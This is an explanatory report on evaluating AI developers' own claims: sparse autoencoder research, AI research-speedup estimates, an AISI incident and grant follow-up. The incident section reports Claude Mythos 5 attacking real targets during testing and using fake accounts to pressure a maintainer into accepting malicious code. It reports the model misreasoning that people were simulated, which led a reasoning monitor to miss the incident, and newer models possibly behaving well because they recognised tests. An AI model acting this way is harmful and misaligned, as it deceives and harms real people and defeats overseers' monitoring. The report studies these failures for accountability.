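A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. Its basic units, or neurons, often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, which Cammarata describes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store several concepts in each neuron.

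A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts again. Write $x$ for the model's activations at one layer. The autoencoder converts them into a much longer list of features $f_1, \ldots, f_m$, none of them negative and most of them zero. Each feature has a direction $v_i$, a list of numbers as long as $x$ and scaled to length 1. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i v_i$, where $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

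$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i,$$

averaged over a large sample of text. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the copy. The second is a penalty on active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength.

If a single feature could reproduce part of the activations exactly at strength $a$, the loss is lowest when its strength is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 3 shrinks to 2.8 and one of strength 0.1 drops to zero. A larger $\lambda$ therefore leaves fewer features active and gives a less accurate copy of the activations.

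After training, a person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and labels the feature, for example "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers can also add a feature's direction to the model's activations, which they call steering, to see how the model's answers change. The loss function does not measure whether a feature has a clear meaning or a practical use, so researchers have to test for both separately.

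### What developers reported in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's first major result, in 2023, came from a very small model with one layer. A rater who wasn't told which were which found features much easier to interpret than neurons. The main worry was that the method would not work on large models. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Christopher Olah, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, was a co-author. In the paper's best-known demonstration, the researchers held the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature at a high value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

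Developers thus had three main signs of progress: ratings of how interpretable the features were, reconstruction scores, and examples of steering. Because of these signs, they invested heavily in the method. In April 2024, Anthropic had 17 people on its interpretability team and was working out how to train larger autoencoders efficiently (Anthropic, 2024). Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling the method to larger models and doing more basic research on it.

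Some outsiders were sceptical straight away. *EIS XIII* (2024), which reviewed Anthropic's paper in the month it came out, complained of "cherry-picked proofs of concept" and argued that Anthropic had not yet shown that the method was competitive for finding and fixing faults in models. The reviewer also thought that sentences like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" encouraged officials to believe that researchers had solved the problem. In the comments, the reviewer accepted that Olah and his colleagues had been clear about how much work remained.

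Reconstruction scores could also make autoencoders look better than they were. A common score, "loss recovered", compares how well a model predicts text with its own activations, with the autoencoder's copy of them, and with the activations erased. Suppose the prediction loss is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.4 with the copy and 10 with the activations erased. Erasing the activations adds 8 to the loss, and the copy recovers 7.6 of that, or 95%. But a model with a loss of 2.4 may be far weaker than one with a loss of 2.0. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

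Two researchers who worked on the method replied to Bushnaq. Leo Gao basically agreed and called the usual score misleadingly high. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought the loss in computing power was hard to calculate and that nobody yet knew how to measure an autoencoder's quality. He still guessed that the method could be useful. The developers thus knew about the problem with their measures before the large comparisons of 2025.

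### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested the method on 500 concepts taken from the published labels of Google DeepMind's autoencoders for two of its small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, another language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the full set for a concept cost under a cent.

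They compared two abilities. Detection meant recognising whether a passage expressed the concept, including passages that used a related word in a different sense. Steering meant making the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

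The simplest rival that worked inside the model was the difference in means. Researchers average the activations for passages with the concept, subtract the average for passages without it, and use the result as a direction:

$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_+} h_j^+ - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^-,$$

where $h_j^+$ and $h_j^-$ are activations with and without the concept, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of each. A strong match between $w$ and new activations suggests that the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $w$ steers the model.

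| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of extra training) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
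| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The two autoencoder rows show that bad labels caused much of the trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A program that only counted the words in each passage scored 0.914, so 0.917 looks less like a success than it would on its own.

Better selection didn't help with steering. The autoencoder's features steered better than four of the other methods, including linear probes, but much worse than writing a suitable instruction. The Golden Gate demonstration used one striking feature among millions, so it is weak evidence of how well a typical feature steers, and the average score in Wu and colleagues' test was 0.165. However, Templeton and colleagues used a much larger model and fixed the feature's value, whereas Wu and colleagues added to the activations.

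One technical objection is that the autoencoders for the smaller model were made for a version that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. The mismatch probably made little difference, because the autoencoders did even worse at detection on the larger model, where the versions matched.

Most of the testers were at Stanford University, outside the groups that had developed sparse autoencoders. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's former funder, paid for part of the work, and Nanda advised on choosing features. The testers had some stake in the results because they were also introducing their own method, ReFT-r1. In education research, studies by a programme's own developers tend to find larger effects, so ReFT-r1's good result deserves some caution. This concern applies less to the comparison of sparse autoencoders with word counts, prompts and the difference in means, since the testers had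 invented none of these.

### Tests by researchers who wanted the method to work

The next test, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), was partly internal. Nanda and another Google DeepMind researcher, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, were co-authors, and the two lead researchers did the work under Nanda's supervision in MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers.

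The researchers studied probing, in which a simple classifier is trained to read one fact from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A standard linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The alternative probe did the same with a small number of autoencoder features.

A sparse autoencoder calculates its features from a model's activations, so the features can't contain any information that the activations lack. They can help only by making the relevant information easier to find. This should matter most when the training data are poor, so researchers tested 113 datasets under four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. In all four, ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better on average than classifiers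 trained on the autoencoder's features.

The autoencoder could still have been worth using if it added something to the simpler methods, as authors' rankings seemed to add something to review scores at ICML. But the researchers found no combination including the autoencoder that consistently beat combinations of the simpler methods alone. The autoencoder outperformed the simpler methods on some individual datasets. It also seemed promising for finding bad data and misleading correlations, until the researchers got similar results without it.

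In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results" from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and that the advantage disappeared once they had looked hard for a good simple method. They say they "really wanted SAEs to win", and an earlier post of theirs had been more favourable. Like MIRI's report of its own failure, their conclusion is stronger evidence than the same conclusion from a rival would be.

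Their experience also casts doubt on earlier successes. Kantamneni and colleagues note that other researchers had used the method to remove bias from a classifier and to stop a model producing a certain kind of code, among other things. Each of these studies examined a single example in detail, and some used stronger comparisons than others. Researchers had also published surprisingly few negative results, and some may have tried the method, found no benefit and moved on.

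In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from their own work on sparse autoencoders. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike those in the training data. They had hoped that a classifier built from a few meaningful autoencoder features would do better on these unfamiliar prompts, but it did worse than a linear probe, which they described as "really good and cheap". Citing this result and parallel work, the team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders "for the moment".

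Insiders and outsiders had reached similar conclusions within three months. The groups were not fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the probing study and the Google DeepMind study, and Nanda had also advised the Stanford team. But two of the three groups had reason to hope for the opposite result, so shared bias against the method is unlikely to explain their agreement.

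### Why better scores did not produce a better tool

Sparse autoencoder research progressed in 2023 and 2024 by the developers' own measures. Researchers trained larger autoencoders, and people could understand many of the features. Detecting harmful prompts depends instead on whether the features preserve the information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. An autoencoder can reproduce most of a model's activity accurately and still lose a faint signal like this, because the loss function penalises a small error equally whether or not it matters for safety.

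In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Nobody can run this test on a real language model because its true features are unknown, which is also why researchers relied on indirect measures.

*Sparse Coding*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists two other problems with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder trained twice on the same data learns different features each time, so the method has a reliability problem like that of grant panels. Autoencoders can also produce seemingly interpretable features from a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. A high interpretability rating is therefore weak evidence that the features describe what a trained model has learned.

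The early comparisons were also too easy. If a researcher tests steering by comparing a steered model with an unsteered one, almost any effect will look like progress. A developer deciding whether to use the method needs to compare it with the best simple alternative. If word counting reaches 0.914, the autoencoder has added 0.003, however much it has improved since last year. Kantamneni and Engels likewise criticise the field for judging autoencoders mostly by reconstruction and prediction scores instead of by performance on useful tasks.

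Comparing sparse autoencoders with a simpler method is fair only if both do the same job, and the autoencoders' supporters have a good argument that they don't. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that difference in means and similar methods work only for concepts that someone has already thought of. An autoencoder produces features without anyone specifying them in advance, so it might reveal a problem that nobody had suspected. The 2025 tests hardly measured this possible advantage.

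### Replies and later successes

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) is the most direct reply to AxBench. It found that autoencoders could steer nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark if researchers chose and labelled the features with a better procedure. This suggests that the original test seriously underrated the features. But in the original results even LoRA scored well below a written instruction (0.615 against 0.894). The new procedure also uses labelled examples, so it loses part of the method's main attraction, which is that it can work without them.

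Anthropic kept using autoencoders and related methods, mostly to explain behaviour rather than to control it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced the drop to features for detecting harm and refusing requests, which drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

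This is better evidence than a good reconstruction score, because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. A written instruction might also have restored the answers, but it wouldn't have shown where in the model the change came from. A fair comparison would be with another way of finding the responsible direction, such as the difference in means. The result shows that the feature was useful here, but not that a method using less compute would have missed it.

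The method also became part of Anthropic's safety checks. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods, Anthropic used an autoencoder to examine Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Regular use suggests that the people with the best access to the models find the tool worth the effort. Their judgement is still a self-assessment, though, and a team that has spent years building a tool may keep using it out of habit.

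In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published a month earlier, was more critical. It says the older tools taught researchers "a great deal" but "don't speak for themselves", because an expert still has to interpret the output. The method it introduces turns a model's activations directly into text.

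Other researchers applied the method to biology. In July 2025, Anthropic described early work on AI models of proteins and cells as a promising path. *Sparse Coding* includes Google DeepMind's negative results among its critiques, but still estimated that 50 to 100 full-time researchers were working in the area.

### A second look at neurons

In late 2026 some researchers questioned the comparison that had made autoencoders attractive. The 2023 ratings showed that features were easier to interpret than neurons, but this could have been partly because researchers had poor tools for studying neurons. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of a well-known early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the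 same size and training data.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, reports that neurons in language models are also easy to describe and predict. Researchers at Anthropic found something similar. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

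Shone and Dunlap then compared neurons with tools that need extra training. Neurons steered models about as well as the trained tools did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. If these results hold up, neurons are an alternative that takes even less work than the difference in means, since they come with the model and need no labels.

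These claims are only weeks old and deserve the same scrutiny as those of 2023. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's figures on how few neurons matter at any moment come from a single model. inneratom-ai tested 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each word or part of a word, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, which could make the largest models the hardest to understand through their neurons.

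### The change of priorities by December 2026

The two teams that had invested most visibly in autoencoders have both changed direction. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and six co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and would choose practical safety problems and measure its progress on them directly. Engels, whose probing study had failed to find an advantage for autoencoders, was by then helping to set out the team's plans.

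Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team's priorities "shifted substantially" over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing how models think at other levels of detail. He writes that the team's main focus used to be a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Autoencoders were central to that plan, and Lindsey himself had worked on *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

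His reasons include several new needs. Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about what it is doing. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and the company wants to know why. The team has newer tools for this work, including the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Anthropic improved the lens in October 2026.

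A team may drop a long-term plan because it isn't working or because something else has become urgent. The reasons given here are of the second kind, so they don't show whether breaking models down into components was a mistake or would have succeeded with more time. The new work should be easier to judge. If it helps as soon as Lindsey expects, outsiders should be able to see the results by June 2028.

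## AI developers' accounts of their own speed and their models' conduct

Outsiders could test sparse autoencoders because Google DeepMind had released a set of them, but few outsiders can check AI companies' claims about how much AI speeds up their research or how well aligned their current models are. The speedup affects how long alignment researchers have before much more capable systems arrive. In 2026 outside evaluators examined claims of both kinds, mostly about Anthropic.

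### What programmers believed about AI's help

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to compare how much programmers believed AI helped them with its measured effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task, with equal probability.

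| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

With AI, the programmers worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed but believed they had worked at about 1.25 times it, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. The outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, although METR had offered them money for accuracy.

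The programmers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, far above the 0.2 to 0.3 typical of self-ratings. The difference is probably due to feedback, because programmers find out how long a task took with AI or without it, but never both. The reviewers of US energy research had to guess the missing counterfactual, which randomisation supplied here.

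The estimated slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying it to other settings or later models, since AI helps less when someone already knows a large project well.

### Why the slowdown is out of date

Most programmers in the trial used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. During 2025 many programmers switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task while the programmer does something else.

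METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

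The second trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Programmers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Better tools make both problems worse, so estimates for 2026 come mostly from surveys and companies' own records.

### Surveys and internal estimates in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. It distinguished speed from value because people who can build things quickly may build things of little value, such as an elaborate display of their data. Anthropic published several figures about its own staff in the same period, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the figures implied.

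| What the figure measures | Multiple of the level without AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor at Anthropic, April to June 2026 | 8 (compared with 2021–2024) | Company records |
| Output of Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 | Staff survey |
| Technical workers' speed | 3 | METR's survey |
| Value of technical workers' output | 1.4 to 2 | METR's survey |
| Output of an Anthropic researcher, from coding agents alone | About 2.5 | Kwa's estimate |
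| Overall pace of Anthropic's AI progress, April 2026 | "Well short of" 2 | Company estimate |

These figures are more compatible than they look. Suppose a researcher spends a share $\beta$ of their time on code, and AI multiplies the amount of code by $M$ while everything else stays the same. In a standard economic model, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of $U = M^{\beta}$. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that is about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, which AI assistance doesn't supply, so the overall speed-up is smaller. On one estimate that Kwa cites, it is $U^{0.55}$, or about 1.8.

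Kwa lowered his central estimate of $U$ to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that is not much needed. In METR's first trial, programmers allowed to use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 and repeating the calculation gives an overall speed-up of about 1.5. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

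The same formula converts the staff survey's figure of 4 into an overall speed-up of about 2.1. Anthropic put the speed-up at "well short of" 2, so it seems not to have taken its staff's answers at face value, although it has not published its method. METR also had reasons to discount self-reports. Seven people in its survey claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

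Anthropic also used a staff survey in the section of its February 2026 risk report on the dangers of AI that automates research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### Just under two, or about two

Anthropic treats a doubling of its research pace as a threshold, so it matters whether the true speedup is slightly above or below a factor of two. The company sells coding tools, which gives it a commercial reason to report large gains, but it also has a reason to report a speedup below the threshold, because a higher one would invite more scrutiny.

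In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, it gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement could be true and still mislead readers about how close the company was to 2.

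METR then made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

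The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models and so made the company's recent progress look too fast.

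METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, a doubling of the pace means that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast ($1 + 0.8 \times 1$), which is close to Kwa's calculation. The insiders and outsiders may therefore have disagreed more about how to describe the speed-up than about its size. But their agreement on size is weaker evidence because METR relied heavily on the company's own data.

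### Forecasts that depend on the current speed-up

Forecasters use estimates of the current speed-up to predict when AI will automate coding. A simple model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that the speed-up in coding, minus 1, grows exponentially. If the speed-up is $u_0$ today, and AI can take over coding completely once it reaches $u^*$, the wait is

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1},$$

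where $d$ is the time $u - 1$ takes to double. One of the forecasters set $u_0$ at 2, after considering METR's second trial, which suggested 1.04 as a lower bound, and Anthropic's staff survey, which suggested 4. With a doubling time of six months, chosen here for illustration, starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the result by about 28 months, while starting from 4 would bring it forward by nine or ten. The gap between the lowest measurement and the staff's own account is thus worth about three years.

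### Two accounts of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do, was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that some models had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

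XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute found such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Both treated the incident as an alignment failure, and both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer models misbehaved much less. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a milder verdict on Mythos 5, so its agreement on that point is fairly strong evidence. But it also sells the newer models, so it had an interest in finding that they behaved better.

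The two investigators had access to different evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute rebuilt the test as a simulation, read the models' reasoning and questioned them about what the test allowed. The institute could also compare several companies' models, and found similar problems in others. Anthropic can look inside its own models and search their training data. It did both for its September assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during the company's own tests. The search found no single cause in training, and the company called the evidence from inside the models weak.

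### What the model wrote about its own actions

A model's written reasoning is also a self-assessment, and it misled Anthropic at first. In July, the company described three of its own incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

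Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments. It restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through one incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar in the software project case. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with invalid arguments that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

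Anthropic tested an automatic monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. An assessor who relies on a model's explanation can make the same mistake as a grants officer who relies on a research group's own account.

### Why newer models behaved better

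Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped the newer models. The institute says it can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised a test. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. One would expect a fall of this size if training had worked, but also if the newer models were better at spotting tests and behaved well in them, so it is weak evidence for either explanation over the other.

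Models can also look worse than they are when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that real people were simulated.

Anthropic has one piece of evidence that bears more directly on training. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model did better on a separate test of biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify a preferred action. This supports the company's explanation, but it also comes from a test, which Anthropic designed and ran itself.

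### An examiner judging its own examination

The institute had designed the test that went wrong, so it had an incentive to blame the model, which would make it look less careless. Anthropic had the opposite incentive, and in its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for a wider discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely.

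The institute admitted that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", The Record reported. Configuration errors had left some tasks with no permitted solution, and the institute thought this had pushed models towards more drastic methods. Cyber Daily adds that the institute had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, since it had assumed that alignment training made such an instruction unnecessary.

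These errors explain how the model reached real targets and why it had reason to look beyond the permitted route, but not why it deceived someone to get there. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly distinguishes between the test environment, which must prevent harm however badly a model behaves, and the model's conduct, which still needs its own explanation. The errors in the tasks also make it harder to say how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. The rate of nine runs in 43 comes from an unusual test with safeguards switched off, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

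### Who pays the reviewer, and what the reviewer can see

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, on widely varying terms. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared drafts with and without redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the 2026 review or removed any part of it, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. Still, when a company has a veto, readers of a favourable review can't tell how many unfavourable ones, if any, it blocked.

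METR had far better access for its November work on research speed. Unlike an ordinary reader, it could compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

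The greater access also meant that METR could publish less of what it had seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the missing details could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing them might speed up the research that worries METR. But readers cannot check METR's conclusions and have to trust them. METR did at least have the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

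METR's agreement is stronger evidence the more likely METR was to reject an unsound report. If a reviewer endorses 90% of sound reports, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 when it also endorses 80% of unsound ones, and 3 when it endorses only 30% of them. METR had refused to endorse the February report's reasoning, which makes its agreement in November more informative.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the assessment. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to carry out another assessment. The evaluations of teaching programmes suggest that the source of funding can matter even when nobody is dishonest.

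Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its employees. It said evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Other developers may soon need outside reviewers too. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. If each company selects and pays its own auditor, an auditing firm with only one or two AI developers as clients will struggle to meet Anthropic's standard of financial independence.

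## How an alignment funder can weigh a progress report

Alignment funders usually pay for research in advance and decide every year or two whether to pay again. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and bringing new people into the field. It has since increased its giving and sped up its decisions. Faster decisions leave less time to check what a group writes about itself, so it helps to know how past grants turned out.

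### What funders know about their past grants

Little of the follow-up is public. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, assessed 23 grants from a fund that passed donations on to small projects, including AI safety work. The recipients had had at least two years to produce results. Sempere ran a brief web search for each grant and compared what he found with what he thought the fund could have expected.

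| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He put the success rate at 30% to 40%. But the table is consistent with any rate from 26%, counting only the grants that beat expectations, to 74%, counting everything except the six known disappointments. A grant can also be "as successful as expected" without achieving much, if nobody expected much of it.

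The six grants with very little information received 36% of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some grants he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find. He published only two of his assessments in full. In one, he rated a community centre in Moscow "as successful as expected", relying partly on its organiser's own account. He kept the rest private because his judgements were speculative and a wrong one could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk.

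The fund announced its closure in 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* attributes the fund's track record mostly to the judgement of particular people, and concludes that a new team should not inherit the name. If so, even a thorough review of the old grants would reveal little about how well the new team will choose grants.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, checked its own staff's forecasts. Staff who recommend a grant can attach predictions to it, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have employees in two more countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions across all the organisation's causes. Staff had scored 743 of them as true or false, and the average Brier score was 0.217, which is better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

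This score is roughly the uncertainty of the events (0.250, because about half came true), plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. Prieto puts the credit at 0.037, which leaves a calibration penalty of only about 0.004. The staff stated sensible probabilities on the whole but were not very good at telling which predictions would come true. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suspects this is because they spent only seconds or minutes on most predictions. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these. In a later analysis, Prieto found weak evidence of slight overconfidence overall.

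These staff were far better calibrated than the investigators who forecast their own clinical trials, perhaps because they were predicting other people's work. They also had the advantage of usually deciding for themselves whether their predictions had come true. Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, 45% had not been scored true or false, many because staff were waiting until the grant came up for renewal.

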